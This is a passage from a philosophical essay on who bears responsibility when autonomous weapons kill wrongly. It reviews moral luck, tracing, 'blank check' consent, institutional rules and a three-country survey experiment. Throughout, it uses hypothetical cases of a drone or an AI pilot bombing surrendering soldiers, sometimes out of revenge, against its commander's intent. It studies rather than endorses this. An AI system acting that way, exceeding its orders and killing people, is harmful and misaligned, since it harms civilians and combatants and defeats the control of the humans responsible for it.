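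Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he shrugged and said he had been driving carefully. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. It suggests that people have a special connection to harm they cause, even by bad luck. It also explains more easily than Himmelreich's account why the commander owes an apology to the soldiers' families in particular.

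But the lorry driver is not to blame, so his case supports an apology, not a punishment. There may also be a simpler reason why we judge unlucky people more harshly. When a drone bombs surrendering soldiers, we suspect that its commander skipped a check. That suspicion may be reasonable, but it should disappear once we know that both commanders made the same checks.

Michael Zimmerman offers a compromise by distinguishing how responsible people are from what they are responsible for. On this view, the two commanders deserve the same amount of blame, which may be none, but the unlucky one is responsible for one more thing. This would let Himmelreich hold the unlucky commander responsible for the bombing without treating that commander more harshly because of bad luck.

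None of this would persuade Sparrow that the commander is responsible. He already holds artillery officers responsible when the wind carries a shell off course, so he can accept some luck in outcomes. But he objects that the drone's attack was another agent's decision, and a theory of luck does not explain why such a decision should count as luck.

### What the commander judged important

The philosopher Angela Smith discusses forgetting a close friend's birthday. The person who forgot did not choose to, and could hardly have decided at the time to remember. The friend may still feel hurt, because people tend to remember what matters to them. Smith and some other philosophers hold that we are responsible for things that reflect our judgements about what is important, whether or not we control them.

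The view works well for a careless commander. Suppose it never occurred to the commander to ask whether the drone could recognise a white flag, because the commander did not much care whether enemy soldiers could surrender safely. The families would have reason to resent that indifference, and it would be no excuse that the commander had not deliberately ignored the question.

A careful commander is a harder case for the judgement view. This commander asked about white flags, read the test results and decided that the patrol was worth a 2 percent chance of an unlawful strike. Others can ask the commander to defend that judgement, which is roughly Himmelreich's view. But the bombing does not reflect a judgement that surrendering soldiers should die, because the commander thought they should live. In Sparrow's version, the aircraft may have killed them out of revenge, a motive the commander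 never shared. So the judgement view explains why indifference to the soldiers is blameworthy better than it explains why anyone is responsible for their deaths.

It also gives luck no role in determining responsibility, since an indifferent commander whose drone meets nobody on its patrol has the same attitude as one whose drone kills a hundred people.

### Tracing the bombing to an earlier decision

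Tracing theories keep the control condition but apply it to an earlier time, as when we hold drunk drivers responsible for a crash because they decided to drink. The drivers must also have been able to foresee the danger, which is why we excuse someone if a stranger spiked their drink. A commander who launches a drone and then loses contact seems to meet both conditions, since the commander controlled the launch and could foresee that the drone might attack the wrong people.

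However, drinking before driving is wrong even if the driver gets home safely, while sending out a well-tested drone may not be wrong. A better comparison is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel after a doctor has said it is safe to drive. We can trace the crash to the decision to drive, but few people would blame the driver for it. Tracing could therefore make a careful commander responsible for the bombing but not blameworthy, which goes one step further than Himmelreich does.

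This step matters to the families because it lets them say that the commander is responsible for their relatives' deaths and not just for a risk. But Sparrow's objection to moral luck also applies to tracing. The drone decides whom to attack, whereas no other agent decides anything between a drunk driver's drink and the crash. A tracing theorist has to argue separately that the drone's decision does not break the connection between the commander and the deaths. Tracing also covers only foreseeable outcomes, so it works better for mistaken targets than for acts of revenge.

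### Signing a blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept nearly all of Sparrow's argument, including his reasons for excusing the programmers and the machine. But they think he overlooked the possibility that a general or a president could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. They call this a "blank check", because it is clear who will be held responsible but not for how much.

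The person who signs needs no causal connection to the killing apart from the agreement. Champagne and Tonkens compare this with language, in which the word "chair" refers to chairs only because people treat it that way. They admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, which also connects a person to a wrong by decree, but they think informed consent removes the arbitrariness. In return, the signer gets the prestige of high office and should also get the credit if the robots behave well. They compare the signer to a ship's captain, whose job includes accepting blame for what the officers do.

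They expect the arrangement to discourage reckless use, because a president who will be personally punished has good reason to test the robots first. In their view, the robots should not be deployed if nobody is willing to sign. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would agree to do so, since a general refusal might be enough to stop the development of such weapons.

Sparrow considered holding commanders responsible even for machines they did not control, but rejected this as unfair to them. Champagne and Tonkens reply that he imagined other people assigning the responsibility, whereas their officer accepts it freely. They add that anyone coerced into signing is not responsible, and that the responsibility arguably falls on whoever coerced them. It is less clear how free the choice would be in practice, because they want acceptance to be a non-negotiable condition of the office.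 A colonel with thirty years of service who has to sign or give up a promotion is under a lot of pressure, even if not exactly under duress.

### Whether accepting blame makes it deserved

Consent can create some kinds of responsibility. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend cannot pay. But consent does not seem to create blame. A father who sincerely offers to serve his adult son's prison sentence for robbery does not become guilty of the robbery, even if he made the offer before it happened. Champagne and Tonkens write that punishment should go only to those who deserve it, so for their argument to work, consent must make the signer deserve punishment, not merely owe something.

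We can test this by separating the signature from the deployment. Suppose a general signs the check and a colonel, following the rules, later sends out the robots without telling the general. If the robots massacre a village, the general may have to resign, explain and arrange compensation, as agreed. But calling the general a murderer would be as unfair as blaming the officer in Sparrow's example. If the general instead signs the check and also sends out the robots, blame seems more appropriate. But the general has then knowingly exposed the villagers to danger, and Himmelreich could explain the blame by that decision, without the signature.

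An officer who signed a consent form cannot complain that the punishment was a surprise or that nobody had explained the terms. Consent therefore addresses a concern about fairness to the officer, but the villagers' relatives wanted to know who had decided that their families should die, and they cannot learn that from the form.

In a later version of the idea, the "moral gambit", acceptance is meant to be more than a formality. Designers, developers and the officers who deploy a weapon personally accept responsibility for effects they cannot foresee, hoping nothing goes wrong. This acceptance cannot come automatically with a rank, as it does with the blank check. Institutions also have to give these people what they need to make a serious decision, such as software they can interpret, tests of how predictable the weapon is, and records of its development.

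Supporters of the gambit allow it only for weapons meant to disable people or equipment without killing. They think nobody may gamble with other people's lives in this way. Even soldiers, who have given up their right not to be attacked, did so on the understanding that the enemy would kill them intentionally and under the rules of war, not because a commander lost a bet. If this is right, the commander in either surrender case should not have sent the weapon, and may be blameworthy for sending it whether or not they accepted responsibility first. But the objection may rule out too much, because an artillery officer also gambles with the lives of people a stray shell might hit.

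Armies may not enforce these promises either. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and announced in December that it would punish no one. People had controlled the drone throughout, so the Pentagon could not use uncertainty about machine autonomy as an excuse.

Van de Poel and Sand discuss a different way of taking responsibility before one has control. A woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood has no power to build speed bumps, but she can take responsibility for making the roads safer and then get the power she needs, for instance by running for the city council. Taking responsibility in this way is reasonable if she has good reason to believe she can gain enough control. It is usually optional, but it can become a duty if the danger is serious, she is unusually well placed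 to reduce it, or she has a close enough connection to it.

An officer whose drone has bombed surrendering soldiers has all three reasons to take responsibility for preventing another bombing, even without the authority to change the software. The officer can press for new tests, demand a smaller patrol area and refuse to launch until someone fixes the fault. The signer of a blank check accepts blame without having control, whereas this officer promises to gain control. Preventing another bombing does not make the officer responsible for the one that already happened.

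### Letting institutions assign responsibility

Another proposal bases responsibility on institutional rules instead of an individual's consent. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes a drone that clears a room ahead of soldiers and, in a split second, wrongly kills someone inside. The commander could not have followed the drone's calculation or stopped it. Smith thinks that putting the whole burden on the commander would be unfair, but that institutions can still assign responsibility fairly. They should choose rules that people would accept if they did not know whether they would be a politician, a company executive or the lieutenant who has to use the drone.

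Under such rules, the manufacturer might have to compensate the victims while the commander's career suffers and someone else faces criminal charges. Smith, who has taught ethics to future naval officers, also wants the rules to cover people far from the battlefield. He has seen defence consultants' computer simulations that include no civilians but help determine which weapons his students will use.

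*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise maintains that any accountability gap that arises with AI results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. An army can decide in advance who will pay compensation, whose career will suffer and who will answer to an official inquiry, so the claim is plausible for these forms of accountability. Sparrow would say it is not plausible for blame, because no institution can decide who deserves it.

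### Being responsible and holding responsible

This reply reflects an old disagreement about what responsibility is. According to Oimann and Tollon, philosophers before 1962 commonly assumed, as Sparrow does, that being responsible comes before being held responsible. Then P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* suggested reversing the order. On the reading that Oimann and Tollon adopt, our practices of resenting, forgiving and demanding explanations make people responsible.

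They also place Himmelreich on the older side, which is why he and Sparrow can argue about control. Both men think that whether the commander had control helps settle whether the commander is responsible, and they disagree only about whether the commander had it. If either thought that our practices of holding people responsible came first, proving that the commander lacked control would not be enough to show that we should stop demanding explanations from commanders.

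Oimann and Tollon cite Daniel Tigard as an example of the other side. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. Tigard points out that blame is only one of the ways we respond to one another. We may want an explanation from one person and be angry with another. A new machine may complicate these responses, but they can adapt, so he thinks the technology has opened no responsibility gap. A family might therefore demand an explanation from the commander without first settling exactly what the commander controlled.

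One objection to the practice-first view is that a practice can be mistaken. Three-year-olds would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. Defenders of the view usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting. Oimann and Tollon give the example of someone who mistakes a long brown piece of wood in the water for a snake. The fear is reasonable from that person's point of view, but it does not fit the object. Anger at a drone or its commander might also be reasonable in this way without being fitting.

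It is hard to say when resentment of a commander is fitting without mentioning what the commander did, knew and could have prevented. So control is likely to matter again, though as part of an account of our reactions rather than as a separate test. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who believes in responsibility gaps and also thinks that practices come first. Anyone defending both views would have to show that people do not know how to respond when a machine kills, which researchers can study.

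### An experiment in three countries

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's surrender case into an experiment to test the philosopher John Danaher's idea of a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm although nobody deserves punishment. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

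Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. For some participants, the pilot was an experienced human called Woods. For the rest, it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

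Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions but assigned moral responsibility differently. The table gives each difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
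| Human pilot rated more responsible than the machine, by | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General rated more responsible after sending the machine than after sending the human, by | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Machine's average rating | Above the midpoint | Not clearly different from the midpoint | Above the midpoint |
| General's average rating after sending the machine | Above the midpoint | Above the midpoint | Above the midpoint |
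| General's average rating after sending the human | Not clearly above the midpoint | Above the midpoint | Not clearly above the midpoint |

Participants in the three countries answered similarly, with the main exception that Japanese participants held the general responsible even when a human pilot dropped the bomb. The difference between the human pilot and the machine looked largest in Germany, but the test for whether such differences varied by country fell just short of statistical significance.

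When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions. Participants seem to have moved responsibility from the pilot to the general instead of letting it disappear, much as Robillard's view would predict. But they also assigned some responsibility to the machine, which Sparrow and Himmelreich both think was a mistake. Without the machine's share, only the general's is left, and participants considered the general who sent the machine less responsible than the human pilot in the other version. So they blamed the general more for sending a machine, but did not transfer the pilot's whole share.

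Kneer and Christen later write that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command who work with machines, but their own comparison of the two generals suggests the opposite. They also cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who delegated it to a human, so the effect may depend on the situation. Studies also disagree about whether people judge machines themselves less harshly than humans who do the same thing. Some find that they do, and others find that they judge machines as harshly or more harshly.

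*Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) reviews experiments by Caspar and colleagues in which participants acting as commanders reported feeling more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person. Caspar and colleagues also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions. They inferred it from how long participants judged the delay between an action and its effect to be, because people judge this delay to be shorter when they act themselves. By this measure, both the person who gave an order and the person who carried it out had a weaker sense of agency than people acting alone. Oimann and Salatino point out that we hold human commanders responsible anyway, so a weak sense of agency is not an excuse.

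### What the ratings can settle

Sparrow wrote that we typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen's results count against this claim about how people react, at least for their American and German participants. The results also make Danaher's fear of scapegoating more realistic. If people will readily blame a machine, an army or a manufacturer can escape blame by encouraging them to do so.

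But if Sparrow and Himmelreich are right that being responsible comes before being held responsible, the ratings cannot show that the general was responsible. None of the five questions was about what the general controlled or could have foreseen, and a majority could be wrong about either. As Oimann and Tollon point out, the results are a bigger problem for Tigard's side. If our practices make people responsible and we are willing to blame machines, his side has to explain why machines are not responsible too. The likely answer is that blaming a machine is not fitting, but that needs an argument beyond the ratings.

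Himmelreich also appeals to intuitions, so the experiment bears on his argument more directly than his theory suggests. He thinks it is clear to us that we may demand something of the commander, but not whether the commander is responsible for the bombing or only for the risk. Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility "for the death of the surrendering soldiers", and in all three countries participants rated the general who sent the machine above the midpoint. Some of them may have meant that the general should not have taken the risk, and others that the general had to answer for the deaths. We cannot tell from a single number which they meant. The experiment also did not include the kind of targeting mistake Himmelreich discusses.

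It could help to add a version of the experiment in which the general sends the same machine on the same mission and it harms nobody. If people judged that general just as harshly, that would suggest they care about the risk, as Himmelreich does. If they judged the general less harshly, they might believe in moral luck, or they might be treating the deaths in the original version as evidence of carelessness. Telling participants exactly what checks the general had made would help separate these explanations. So would showing every participant both versions, since Kneer and Christen note that side-by-side comparison tends to reduce bias in such judgements.
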